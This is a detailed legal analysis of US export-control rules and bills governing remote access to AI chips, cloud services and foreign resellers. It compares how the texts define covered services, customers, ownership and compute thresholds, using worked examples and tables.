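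WilmerHale points out that the November 2026 rule does not define remote access. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips and servers bound for a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12 million aggregate TPP (quoted in *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, National Law Review, 2026). The access must be "to or for" a company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. In the preamble, BIS describes the control as covering "direct or indirect access". The duties fall on hardware suppliers and then on whoever possesses the hardware, so a company can have obligations under the rule without meeting any definition of a cloud provider.

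### Processing, and on what hardware

All five texts cover processing, but only the November rule specifies the kind of processor. Under the 2024 proposal, a cheap virtual server that runs a shop's website and a cluster of 16,000 H100s are both IaaS products. This breadth suits a measure against hackers, who often want a small server with an American address, but almost all of the accounts covered would be irrelevant to frontier training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that BIS expected the proposal to affect about 25 core providers directly. BIS's upper estimate included almost 2,000 firms that resell telecommunications services the definition might cover.

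IAPS sets out three options for which hardware a law could cover: only the control-list entries for AI chips and computers, everything on the Commerce Control List, or every item subject to the export regulations. The third option adds EAR99, the category for ordinary goods with no entry of their own on the list. The November rule follows the first approach, the Senate bill the second and the House bill the third.

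The House has moved towards broader coverage. The previous U.S. Congress considered a version of the remote access bill that applied only to items on the Commerce Control List, and only to a person who used "the functions of the item". The version introduced in 2025, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, dropped the list and added "any other form of access" that the Secretary might specify by regulation. Before passing the bill, the House removed that catch-all and inserted the finding of serious risk, but it did not restore the list. Under the text it passed, BIS could restrict remote access even to an office server with ordinary American components, if the Secretary made the finding.

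### Storage and networks

NIST's definition of IaaS lists processing, storage, networks "and" other fundamental resources. The 2024 proposal and S. 5616 use "or" instead, so a product that supplies only storage meets that part of their definitions. But the customer must also be able to run its own software on the product, which a service that only stores files doesn't allow.

BIS seems to have wanted broad coverage anyway. According to Morrison Foerster, the comments accompanying the 2024 proposal placed content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution within the definition. A content delivery network keeps copies of files close to the people who request them, a proxy forwards traffic under its own address, and domain name resolution turns a site's name into a numerical address. All three can help an attacker hide or spread malicious files, but a developer cannot train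 a model on them. They also fit poorly with the requirement that the customer run software "that is not predefined". A court would start with the text, so a provider of plain storage or domain names would have had a reasonable defence.

Networking also matters in the November rule, which counts data centres together as "linked" if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The National Law Review quotes BIS as including "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure". The Malaysian operator therefore could not stay below the threshold by dividing a Beijing developer's chips between two sites that work as one. Storage adds nothing to the total, because disks have no total processing performance.

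### Software of the customer's choosing

The 2024 proposal separates infrastructure from finished applications mainly through the phrase "software that is not predefined", but it does not define "predefined". A developer who installs an operating system on a rented machine is clearly using infrastructure, and a person who types questions into a chatbot is clearly using a finished application. A developer that sends its own training code to a managed service is harder to classify, because it runs a program that it wrote but the provider chooses the operating system, the machines and the supporting tools.

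The words that follow, "including operating systems and applications", could be two examples of what a customer can run, in which case running an application is enough. They could also mean that the customer must be able to run both, which would exclude most managed training. The proposal's next sentence favours the first reading because it describes what a consumer "typically" controls, which allows for exceptions. NIST's definition does not include "typically", and it classifies a service as platform as a service (PaaS) if the provider keeps control of the operating system. The Senate bill uses NIST's meaning, so the same boundary applies there.

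The 2024 proposal also covers "managed" products, in which the provider "is responsible for some aspects of system configuration or maintenance". A company that rents out servers and installs security updates on them plainly fits. A provider that hides the operating system from customers is responsible for much more than "some aspects", so the sentence covers it less clearly. S. 5616 has no such sentence. A provider could argue that the omission was meant to exclude managed services, but a missing explanatory sentence is weak evidence of congressional intent.

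These distinctions do not affect the House bill or the November rule, because neither depends on how much of the system the customer controls.

### Free trials and other unpaid use

The 2024 proposal covers "complimentary or 'trial' offerings", and the phrase "makes otherwise available" in S. 5616 has much the same effect. Trials matter a great deal for cybercrime, because an attacker can open many free accounts under false names. They matter less for training large models, because no provider offers unknown customers a free trial of thousands of GPUs.

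Large-scale unpaid use exists in other forms. An investor may give a start-up computing power in return for shares, or a company may let an affiliate use its cluster without charge. The 2024 wording fits the second arrangement poorly, because it defines a customer as someone who contracts with the provider and an account as "a formal business relationship", and two companies in the same group may have neither a contract nor such a relationship. Under the November rule, a data centre provides access whether or not anybody pays for it.

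### US persons and their subsidiaries

The 2024 proposal defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, an entity organised under American law "(including foreign branches)" or any person located in the United States. An American cloud company that runs a site in Malaysia through a branch is therefore a US provider there, because the branch is legally part of the company. If it runs the site through a subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia, the subsidiary is a separate company that is neither organised under American law nor located in the United States. Morrison Foerster thought that BIS might later clarify that foreign subsidiaries fell outside the definition.

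This could remove many overseas data centres from the rule, because a group can choose where to incorporate the company that contracts with customers. That result is less certain under the definition of a US product, because the product may be American if the American parent still owns the servers, even though the subsidiary sells it. The subsidiary might then count as a foreign reseller, with duties imposed through the parent.

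The definition also covers the US operations of foreign companies. A Chinese cloud company that operates a data centre in Virginia is, at least for that business, a person located in the United States, so it would have to verify its foreign customers just as an American competitor would.

S. 5616 contains almost the same definition of a US person but uses it to identify foreign customers, not to limit which providers the bill covers. Read literally, the bill would require a Malaysian provider to check an Indonesian customer under American standards. Courts would probably have read it more narrowly, because they presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise.

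Under the RASA bills and the November rule, the provider's place of incorporation hardly matters, because the American item brings the transaction under US law. WilmerHale notes that the new data-centre control has no exception for sites operated by US-headquartered companies. The customer's location matters more, at least in the Senate bill. If an engineer from the Beijing developer logs in from California to a cluster in Texas, the Senate bill does not apply, because the access does not come from outside the United States. The House bill does apply, because the engineer is not at the same location as the chips.

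### How eight services fare

The table below shows how the five texts apply to one case. The customer is a developer headquartered in Beijing, and the provider is an American company that owns and directly operates a data centre in Malaysia with 16,000 H100s. The customer's use exceeds the November threshold wherever the service uses AI chips.

In managed training, the customer uploads its own code and the provider runs the underlying system. With a fine-tuning interface, the customer uploads examples and the provider's software uses them to adjust the provider's model. In hosting, the customer uploads a finished model and the provider runs it on request. In colocation, the customer brings its own servers. For the two RASA bills, "yes" means BIS could regulate the service after the Secretary made the required finding of risk.

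| Service | 2024 proposal | S. 5616 | House RASA | Senate RASA | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal GPU rental | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual machines with GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Managed training | Doubtful, leaning yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning interface | No | No | Doubtful, leaning yes | No | Doubtful |
| Bulk storage | Doubtful | Doubtful, leaning no | Yes | Doubtful, leaning no | No |
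| Colocation | No | No | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
| Hosting the customer's model | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selling access to the provider's model | No | No | Doubtful, leaning yes | No | Doubtful |

The first two rows present little difficulty. The 2024 proposal names "bare-metal servers" and "virtual private servers" as examples. Under the Senate bill, a provider is unlikely to succeed in arguing that a negotiated ten-week lease of a whole cluster is not a cloud service in NIST's sense because NIST expects customers to obtain capacity on demand. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, gives as its example a Chinese firm that rents a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre.

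It is doubtful whether the two 2024 texts cover managed training, because of the dispute over "predefined" software. The 2024 proposal probably does, partly because it mentions managed products. Morrison Foerster also says that providers would have to report agreements by US persons to train dual-use foundation models for foreign persons. BIS evidently did not want providers to avoid the rule by running the training themselves.

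For hosting, it is unclear whether a model counts as software or data. Running a model requires its weights and a program that performs calculations with them. If the customer supplies both in one package, it is running its own software. If it uploads only the weights in a standard format, the provider can argue that the program was predefined and that the weights are data. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter", which gives that argument some support. This distinction is a poor basis for a legal boundary because the chips perform the same calculations in either case.

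A customer of a fine-tuning interface supplies examples and a few settings, but none of the customer's own code runs on the machines, so the service falls outside the 2024 wording. It is unclear whether, under the November rule, a customer who can only submit a file has "access" to the performance of the chips that process it. BIS's reference to indirect access and the words "to or for" suggest that the customer may. The question will seldom arise, because it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold and most fine-tuning jobs need far fewer.

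The Senate bill applies NIST's condition that the customer be able to run software. The sponsors' press release lists "servers, processors and storage" as examples of cloud infrastructure services, which seems to support covering bulk storage, but a press release cannot remove that condition. The House bill has no such condition, so remote access to a storage server can qualify.

Under the House bill, even a developer's use of its own colocated servers could be remote access. If the Beijing developer owned servers in Malaysia and logged in to them from home, it would be a foreign person with access to an item from another location, and the definition does not require anyone else to own the item. Yet the colocation company, which supplies power, space and a cable, may not be providing that access.

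The November rule raises the separate question of whether a colocation company makes a transfer when the use of its tenant's chips changes. The Beijing developer would already need a licence to obtain its own chips, so the new control matters mainly when the tenant is another company that rents the chips to Chinese customers. That tenant plainly possesses the chips, while the colocation company houses them but cannot log in or choose who uses them. BIS's preamble refers to the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer", and the building's owner could be the "owner" in that list. But the colocation company does not seem to make a transfer, because it has no control over the change in use.

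One exception to the November rule covers access to computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content. The exception applies only if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that a system that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. A Beijing retailer could use the exception to host a model that ranks its products, but it would lose the exception if it also used the capacity to write product descriptions.

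### Whether to add platforms to the Senate bill

The think tank IAPS argues that the Senate bill covers too little because it includes infrastructure as a service (IaaS) but not managed platforms. It recommends that the Banking Committee add platform as a service (PaaS) as NIST defines it, "including any machine learning as a service or comparable managed services" that let a consumer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the bill's limit to items on the Commerce Control List.

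The case for covering managed training services is strong. A developer can often move its code to such a service with modest changes, and a licence requirement that applied only to bare machines would give both the developer and the provider a reason to switch. If the government's concern is the training of a dangerous model, it has no obvious reason to care who maintains the operating system.

The restriction to IaaS also means that the Senate bill could miss some of its own examples of dangerous use. These include training models that help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control, as well as access to tools for offensive cyber operations and surveillance with spyware. A vendor can keep such tools on its own servers and sell customers a login. NIST would class that as software as a service (SaaS), which the bill would not cover even if it were extended to PaaS.

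IAPS's wording covers more than managed training. "Fine-tune" also covers the fine-tuning interface, and "operate" covers hosting a customer's model. Both additions make sense if the aim is to control running advanced models as well as training them. "Operate" is less clear when a company builds a product on a model it accesses through the provider's interface. In ordinary speech the provider operates that model, but BIS could argue that the company operates it too. If Congress wants to exclude such customers, it should exclude them expressly.

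However, IAPS itself warns that a broad law "risks handing the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services". Platforms run booking sites, payroll programs and the servers behind mobile apps, and the Commerce Control List covers much besides AI chips, including some equipment with strong encryption. If the law included PaaS, BIS's power could in principle extend to a Chinese hotel's booking site. BIS would be unlikely ever to use that power on a hotel, because the law requires a demonstrated serious risk.

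Providers would still have to prepare for regulations they could not predict. In its January 2026 note on the broader House bill, Crowell & Moring warned of significant disruption to cloud companies' compliance operations.

A drafter could largely answer both objections by including every type of service but limiting the hardware to AI chips and the computers that contain them. A provider could not avoid the law by renaming its service, and a hotel's website would stay outside it. IAPS lists a chip-only scope as an option but prefers the whole control list, which would preserve authority over other controlled items, such as the electronic design automation software used to design chips. For a law aimed only at frontier training, the narrower hardware list seems better, because AI chips are the one resource that the developer cannot replace with an ordinary server.

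Another weakness of the Senate bill is that it adopts NIST's definition "or any successor publication", which would let NIST widen or narrow an export-control law by revising a technical paper. If NIST never revises the paper, BIS will be applying terms from 2011 until the power expires ten years after enactment. The 2024 proposal avoids this dependence on NIST by stating its definition in full.

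### Access to the provider's own model

IAPS believes that the House bill appears to cover SaaS, even though a SaaS customer, who buys answers from a finished model, is further from the chips than any other customer in the table. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* takes the same view and gives SaaS and IaaS as examples of the access that BIS could regulate. The text supports this reading because software, like a server, can be an item under the Export Control Reform Act, and the House definition requires only that a foreign person have access to the item through a network.

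A provider could reply that its customer has access to the model's answers and not to the model. BIS has long reasoned similarly about hosted software. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this reasoning applies only if foreign users receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The provider's reply is weaker under the House bill, because Congress would be passing the bill largely to overcome this reasoning. A court would have little reason to read the old limit back into the new definition.

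The government has already restricted access to AI models without such a statute. In June 2026, the Commerce Secretary imposed controls on Anthropic's models through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for transactions that might not otherwise require one. According to IAPS, this letter required a licence to export, reexport or transfer two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals worldwide.

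The letter applied to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States in any manner". When somebody in Paris sends a question to Fable 5 on an American server, the answer goes to Paris but the weights do not. IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered such remote use. If it covered only the weights, Anthropic could have kept the service open and not sent copies of the models abroad. If it also covered remote use, the Commerce Department was treating a hosted service as an export, contrary to BIS's published advice.

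IAPS infers from the shutdown that Anthropic took the letter to cover remote access. The inference is sensible, but Anthropic's reading is weak evidence of what the law requires, because a company that risks penalties will often follow the widest plausible reading of an order while it asks the government to clarify.

The letter's legal basis did not settle the matter either. The letter relied on controls over military-intelligence uses and users, and it gave the models no classification number. A classification would have stated technical limits and identified the controlled part of the model. The one entry for model weights, 4E091, belonged to the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster lists it among the provisions that the November rule removed.

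BIS has a separate power over services that Americans knowingly perform for foreign military-intelligence bodies, which it can use without showing that anything was exported. That power could justify an order to cut off a Chinese intelligence unit using Fable 5. It is a poor fit for an order covering every foreign national, because most have no connection with any such body.

IAPS takes this episode as a reason to address SaaS explicitly. If Congress stated what BIS may and may not do about access to models, the executive branch would have less need to rely on ill-suited powers. The House bill would supply the authority, but its main limit is a finding by the Secretary that a use "could pose" a serious risk, and it applies to any foreign person. A future Secretary could make that finding about a model and cut off a hospital in France along with a weapons laboratory in China. If Congress wants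 BIS to control hosted models, it should add a technical threshold for the model and narrow the class of users covered.

The November rule may affect access to models in another way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the preamble extends the restriction to computing power supplied to an unrestricted customer that is "training", "participating in the training" of, or "providing" models for a D:5 company. The first two terms cover a firm that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, but the third could also cover a good deal of ordinary business.

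Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, from a data centre in Malaysia and sells access to its own chatbot. One client, a Beijing retailer, accounts for 1% of the traffic. The Singapore company is "providing" a model to a Chinese company, and the data centre is supplying the Singapore company with more than 12 million TPP. If BIS counts all the chips behind the chatbot, the data centre needs a licence. If it counts only the capacity that serves the retailer, equivalent to about ten chips, the data centre is far below the threshold.

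The second reading fits the regulation better, because the licence requirement in § 744.24 applies to access "to or for" the restricted company, and 99% of the work is for somebody else. A preamble can explain a regulation but cannot add to its text. Even the second reading leaves companies with many Chinese clients uncertain because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes, the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the access of separate restricted customers. A chatbot company with a hundred Chinese clients, each using the equivalent of ten H100s, would exceed the threshold if their access is added together but stay well below it if each client is counted separately.

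## Defining foreign resellers and foreign customers

An American cloud company may sell computing power to a foreign firm that resells it, and the developer that uses it may be registered in one country, managed from another and owned by shareholders in a third. A rule needs to define the reseller to establish who is responsible for sales that the cloud company never sees, and the customer to establish which developers the rule covers. American drafters have used nationality, headquarters and ownership to define the customer, and the same developer can meet one of these tests but not another.

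### Who counts as a foreign reseller

Executive Order 13984 defines a "Reseller Account" as an account for someone who will offer the provider's infrastructure to a third party. Executive Order 14110 added a definition of a foreign reseller. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) keeps that definition, under which a foreign reseller is a foreign person who has established an infrastructure account to provide infrastructure products "subsequently, in whole or in part, to a third party".

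The words "in part" make the definition broad. A Malaysian software firm that rents 500 GPUs from an American cloud, uses 400 and sublets 100 is a reseller. The words "has established" cause more trouble, because they seem to refer to why the firm opened the account. A firm that opened an account for its own work and began subletting a year later could argue that it never established the account for resale.

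To count as a reseller, a company must also resell the computing infrastructure itself. A foreign company that builds a finished chatbot on American machines and sells logins is an ordinary cloud customer, and nobody has to identify its users.

### The US provider's responsibility for its resellers

The Commerce Department has little direct power over foreign resellers, but it can penalise their American suppliers, which can cut them off. Section 7.303 of the 2024 proposal therefore requires a US provider to "ensure" that each foreign reseller of its products has a written programme for identifying customers and follows it. The provider must notify the department before it supplies a new foreign reseller, list all its foreign resellers and certify their programmes every year. If the department asks for a reseller's written programme, the provider has ten calendar days to produce it.

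A provider must "take steps to close" a reseller's account if it receives evidence that the reseller is neglecting its programme or making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious cyber activity. It must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of malicious use. These instructions are hard to reconcile, because the first requires the provider to start closing the account at once, while the second implies that the reseller gets a chance to improve.

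It is also unclear how much a provider must do to "ensure" compliance. If the Malaysian reseller shows its American supplier a sound written programme and then accepts forged documents from its customers, § 7.303, read literally, makes the provider responsible because the reseller has not implemented the programme. But the duties to close the account and end the relationship depend on evidence and knowledge, which suggests that the department was more concerned with providers that ignore warnings than with those that a reseller deceives. A final rule should settle this, because a provider that faced penalties for every error in another company's files might stop selling through small foreign resellers.

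The proposal's cross-references also conflict. Section 7.303(b) requires resellers to carry out periodic reviews, in which customers report new beneficial owners and the reseller rechecks its information about them. Sections 7.302(c) and 7.303(e), which also list resellers' obligations, omit those reviews. If the reviews are not required, a reseller could check a customer when the customer opened its account and never learn that a Chinese group had bought the customer the next year.

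American resellers count as US providers under the proposal, so a Texas reseller of a larger company's cloud needs its own customer identification programme, although it may adopt the larger company's by agreement. If the Texas firm sells to a Malaysian reseller, it must make sure that the Malaysian firm identifies its own customers.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed the clearest legal basis for the duties concerning foreign resellers. That order had required the Commerce Department to make US providers ensure that foreign resellers verified their customers. Order 13984, which remains in force, contains no such instruction. The department could reasonably argue that a provider cannot know who obtains its service unless its resellers check, but a direct instruction from the President would be safer.

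### The second and third resale

Suppose an American cloud provider sells computing capacity to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur. That company sells it to a reseller in Jakarta, which rents the machines to a developer. The provider has a contract only with the Kuala Lumpur company.

The Jakarta company fits the 2024 definition of a foreign reseller because it provides infrastructure to a third party and has an account, though with another reseller. Section 7.303 covers US providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell, and "otherwise allow" could extend to the Jakarta company. But the remedies assume that the provider deals directly with the reseller. Here the US provider has no account to close, and it cannot collect annual forms from a company it may not know exists.

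The Kuala Lumpur reseller satisfies its own programme by identifying its customer, the Jakarta reseller. Unless the Jakarta company must also have a programme, no record contains the developer's name. The broader reading is therefore better, because under the narrower one a single extra resale would defeat the rule. In practice, the cloud provider would have to write the duty into its contract with the Kuala Lumpur company, which could then resell only to firms that accepted the same terms.

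The November 2026 rule covers indirect access through any number of intermediaries. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the licence requirement even at a site in an allied country. According to WilmerHale, anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it is liable.

This suits a data-centre operator better than a reseller. If the Jakarta reseller reassigns 1,000 H100s from a local bank to a developer in Beijing, it alone knows about the change, but it has no chips. The operator, which has them, may notice only a change in network traffic. A reseller that decides who gets which machines might count as the "other party making the transfer" in BIS's preamble. BIS could also accuse the reseller of causing or aiding a violation, which the export regulations separately forbid. If the operator knew nothing, BIS would then have to explain what violation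 had occurred.

The case is harder still if the Beijing developer rents 500 H100s from each of three resellers at the same data centre. Each block has about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million, but together they have about 23.7 million. The resellers know the developer's name but not the total. The operator could calculate the total if it knew that the three resellers had the same customer.

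The rule puts pressure on such arrangements when the operator next buys chips. Under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), which the National Law Review quotes, a data centre's "declining or being unable" to supply enough information about its customers is a red flag. Unless the chip seller resolves the flag before shipping, it is presumed to know of a restricted use. An operator whose resellers keep their customers' names secret cannot supply that information, so it has a strong reason to demand the names. It has less reason to do so if it needs no more chips. Katten advises companies to use contracts that prohibit use by restricted customers and resale to them, and that include rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

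### Resellers that own their servers

The Malaysian operator that owns 16,000 H100s is not a foreign reseller under the 2024 proposal, although it sells the same service to the same kind of customer. It bought servers rather than cloud services, so it has no account with a US provider to resell. Its service is not a US product either, because no American owns it and it runs outside US territory. No US provider would therefore be responsible for the operator's customers.

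Some firms could rent out their own servers and resell an American company's capacity from the same building. Identity checks would apply only to the resold capacity, so a customer could avoid them by asking for the firm's own servers.

The November rule and both versions of RASA avoid this gap because their coverage is tied to American chips. But none of the three covers an operator that uses Chinese-made chips outside US jurisdiction.

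The November rule also treats the two kinds of business differently when they buy chips. The Malaysian operator now needs a licence for any new shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia, whoever its customers are. A company does not need this licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. American clouds may therefore supply a growing share of new capacity in Malaysia, some of it through local resellers. The Commerce Department meant to supervise those resellers through the 2024 proposal, which it has not finalised.

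### Nationality, headquarters and ownership

House RASA applies to any foreign person, including those from friendly countries. The 2024 proposal also uses nationality, defining a foreign customer as any customer that is not a US person. A company organised under American law is a US person even if a Chinese group owns all of it.

The proposal corrects for that by testing beneficial ownership. An American company is exempt from the checks only if all its beneficial owners are also US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The rule therefore covers a Delaware company in which an investor in Shanghai holds 30%.

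Because only individuals count, the test works poorly for companies owned by other companies. If a Chinese state-owned company owns 60% of a joint venture, a Malaysian company owns 40%, and a Malaysian chief executive runs it, no individual owns a quarter of it. The reseller might therefore record the chief executive as the person with substantial control. The proposal's minimum list of information includes the customer's principal place of business but not its corporate parent, so a provider could comply in full without knowing the parent, on which the November rule depends.

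Senate RASA's definition of "foreign person of concern" lists only four countries. It therefore excludes Belarusian companies, which the November rule covers because Belarus is in Country Group D:5.

The November rule keeps the test that BIS adopted for chip shipments in October 2023, which looks at where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the test is aimed at foreign subsidiaries and branches, but it also covers offshore holding companies. Alibaba Group, for example, is a Cayman Islands company with its head office in Hangzhou, so a test based on place of incorporation would miss it. Moving the head office to Hong Kong would not exempt it, because the rule counts Hong Kong as part of China, according to A&O Shearman.

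The test is so broad that it covers some well-known companies it shouldn't. Volvo Cars is headquartered in Gothenburg, but its majority owner, Geely, is headquartered in Hangzhou, China. If Volvo rented 800 H100s in Sweden to train driver-assistance software, the data centre would exceed the threshold and need a licence.

A definition based on a company's ultimate parent can be too narrow for joint ventures. A Chinese partner with 60% of the shares is probably the ultimate parent. With two equal partners, there may be no single parent, and the answer depends on who appoints the managers. If five unconnected Chinese companies each own 15% of a firm run from Singapore, Chinese shareholders own 75% of it, but none is an obvious parent.

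The tests give different results for nationals of a listed country who work for an American firm. For example, a Chinese engineer without US permanent residence might live in California and log in to her employer's cluster in Texas. Under the 2024 proposal, she is a US person while she lives in California, and the customer is her employer in any case. Export law normally treats her as a foreign person, so House RASA would reach her unless the Secretary's finding of serious risk excluded ordinary employees. Senate RASA could apply only if she logged in from abroad, such as on a visit to Shanghai. Her employer would then have to determine whether her nationality made her a person of concern.

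The November rule covers companies, so an individual user's nationality does not matter. The rule does not apply when staff at an American company's laboratory in Beijing use the company's chips in Malaysia. This leaves a gap if the government is worried about the skills that engineers in Beijing acquire, but it means employers do not have to screen their staff by nationality.

### Whether Chinese ownership alone requires a licence

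Law firms describe the November test differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes customers "owned or controlled by individuals or entities in" the listed countries. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to customers "ultimately owned by a company headquartered in" one of them. Morrison Foerster and A&O Shearman mention only headquarters and ultimate parent. Under Jones Day's description, the rule could cover a company run from Singapore if an investor in Shanghai owned it.

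The difference probably comes from Note 3. The licence requirement in § 744.24(a)(1) mentions only headquarters and ultimate parents, but Note 3 directs exporters to find out whether anyone based in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls any of the data centre's customers, even through other companies. According to Holland & Knight, the note appears to widen the meaning of ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership.

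The first provision states which customers require a licence, while the note describes the information an exporter needs to show that it did not know of such a customer. An exporter can hardly identify an ultimate parent without tracing the owners, so the note makes sense without being read to widen the restriction. Moreover, an individual shareholder is not a company and has no headquarters.

BIS has also shown that it can write an ownership test. Sheppard Mullin's *Not Your Usual Monday* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to foreign affiliates in which they held 50% or more, directly or indirectly. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025. The rule set a percentage and added together the shares of several listed owners, while Section 744.24 does neither. BIS (2026) announced the November rule as "further aligning" remote access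 with the controls on shipments, which use the headquarters test.

The broader reading has some support. The note is part of the regulation, and BIS explains in the preamble that the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a Beijing company gives its overseas AI unit to its own shareholders and the unit moves its managers to Singapore, the unit no longer has a Chinese parent, but the same people still own both businesses.

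Holland & Knight's point about control could let BIS deal with some of these cases under the rule's current text. If the Beijing company keeps only 30% of the shares but can still appoint the unit's directors, BIS could reasonably call it the unit's ultimate parent. If the two companies truly separate, common shareholders are not enough to make the Beijing company the parent. BIS could then send a supplier an "is informed" letter about a particular transaction. To require a licence for every such company, it should amend the rule and state how much ownership counts.

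### A Singapore company with a Cayman parent

A developer in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, from a Malaysian reseller of an American cloud. The American company owns and directly runs the data centre in Malaysia. The developer's managers work in Singapore. The developer's only shareholder is a Cayman Islands holding company with no staff of its own, whose directors also meet in Singapore. The founder, a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, owns 40% of the holding company, and no other investor owns more than 10%.

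Under the 2024 proposal, the Malaysian company is a foreign reseller and the developer is a foreign customer. The founder is a beneficial owner if he exercises substantial control, and his indirect shareholding probably also makes him one. The American cloud provider would have to ensure that the reseller identified the developer and the founder, but nobody would need permission for the rental.

House RASA would let BIS require a licence, whatever the founder's citizenship, because the developer is foreign and uses an American item over a network. The result under the Senate bill is doubtful. Neither the developer nor its managers are in China, so BIS would have to treat the founder's nationality or influence as a sufficient tie.

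Under the November rule, the rental needs no licence. The developer has its headquarters in Singapore, and so in substance does its Cayman parent, since a registered address without staff is unlikely to count as a headquarters. The founder is not a parent company. Note 3 applies to owners located in a listed country, whatever their citizenship, so its wording does not cover a Chinese citizen in Singapore either. The chip supplier should still obtain a record of the ownership, because leaving the question unanswered could create a presumption of knowledge.

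Small changes in the facts alter the results. The table assumes that the Secretary has made the risk finding that each RASA bill requires.

| Change in the facts | 2024 proposal | House RASA | Senate RASA | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Identity checks | BIS could require a licence | Doubtful | No licence |
| The founder moves to Shanghai but the managers stay in Singapore | Identity checks | BIS could require a licence | Doubtful, leaning yes | No licence |
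| The founder and senior managers run the group from Shanghai | Identity checks | BIS could require a licence | Probably the same | Licence |
| The developer trains the model for a Beijing company | Identity checks | BIS could require a licence | Doubtful | Licence |
| A Shanghai company buys 60% of the Cayman parent | Identity checks | BIS could require a licence | Probably the same | Licence |
| The Malaysian company owns the servers and runs the site itself | No checks | BIS could require a licence | Doubtful | No licence for the rental |

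Jones Day's wording would change the result in the second row. The founder would be an individual in China, and if his 40% gave him control, the rental would need a licence even though the company's management had not moved.

The sale to the Shanghai company is the hardest case to administer. If it happens in the fifth week of a ten-week training run, the developer continues the same work on the same chips. BIS would have to say that the data centre's use changed when shares in a Cayman company were sold, although the American operator did nothing and may not have heard of the sale. Only the Malaysian reseller has a contract with the developer, so the operator would need the reseller to require the developer to report any change in ownership, and to pass that report on.

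## Setting the amount of computing power that triggers the rule

A restricted customer may rent one GPU for an afternoon or tens of thousands for several years, so a rule on rentals must set the amount that requires a licence. American regulators have measured that amount by the computation used to train a model, the capacity of the chips a customer can use, and the customer's share of a data centre. The November 2026 rule uses capacity and requires a licence above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' performance scores. A cluster of that size is much too small to train a frontier model from scratch but large enough to adapt one and run it for many users.

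### What each trigger requires someone to observe

Under Executive Order 14110, since revoked, a cloud customer's model counted as large if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a single cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. This test was to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed when calculating with 16-bit numbers. The department's 2024 proposal based its definition of "large AI model" on the order but left the technical conditions to later notices.

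Developers can count the operations in their own training runs, but a cloud operator can only work out an upper limit from its billing records. If a customer rents 16,000 H100s for ten weeks, the chips can perform at most 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers, so the operator can rule out a run of 10²⁶. It can't rule one out if the customer may be using 8-bit numbers, because the limit is then twice as high. The operator also doesn't know whether the customer trained one model or several, or began the work on another company's machines. A run passes 10²⁶ operations only towards its end, so a licence requirement would have to rely on the customer's forecast. Operation counts work better in laws that place duties on developers, such as the EU's AI Act (10²⁵) and California's SB 53 (10²⁶).

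An operator can measure capacity more easily, since it knows which chips it has assigned to whom before any work begins. Capacity is harder to count for on-demand services. If a Beijing company's account lets it run up to 1,000 H100s but the company never runs more than 100, the operator "provides access" to 1,000 chips in one sense and 100 in another. BIS should state which figure it means.

A capacity test also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. Renting 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the November threshold, but renting 700 for three years does not, even though the longer rental supplies more than 380 times as much computation.

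BIS reads its 2023 control as covering a Chinese company that takes more than half of a data centre's computing power, though lawyers dispute this reading. Under this share test, the operator needs to know the site's total capacity as well as the customer's part of it. A customer with 49% of a 100,000-chip site falls below the threshold, even though it has 49,000 chips. An operator can also lower a Chinese customer's percentage by installing more servers, without reducing the number that customer uses.

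Still, a share gives some idea of whom a site mainly serves, and chip sellers have used it that way. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia had previously refused only cloud companies that rented more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

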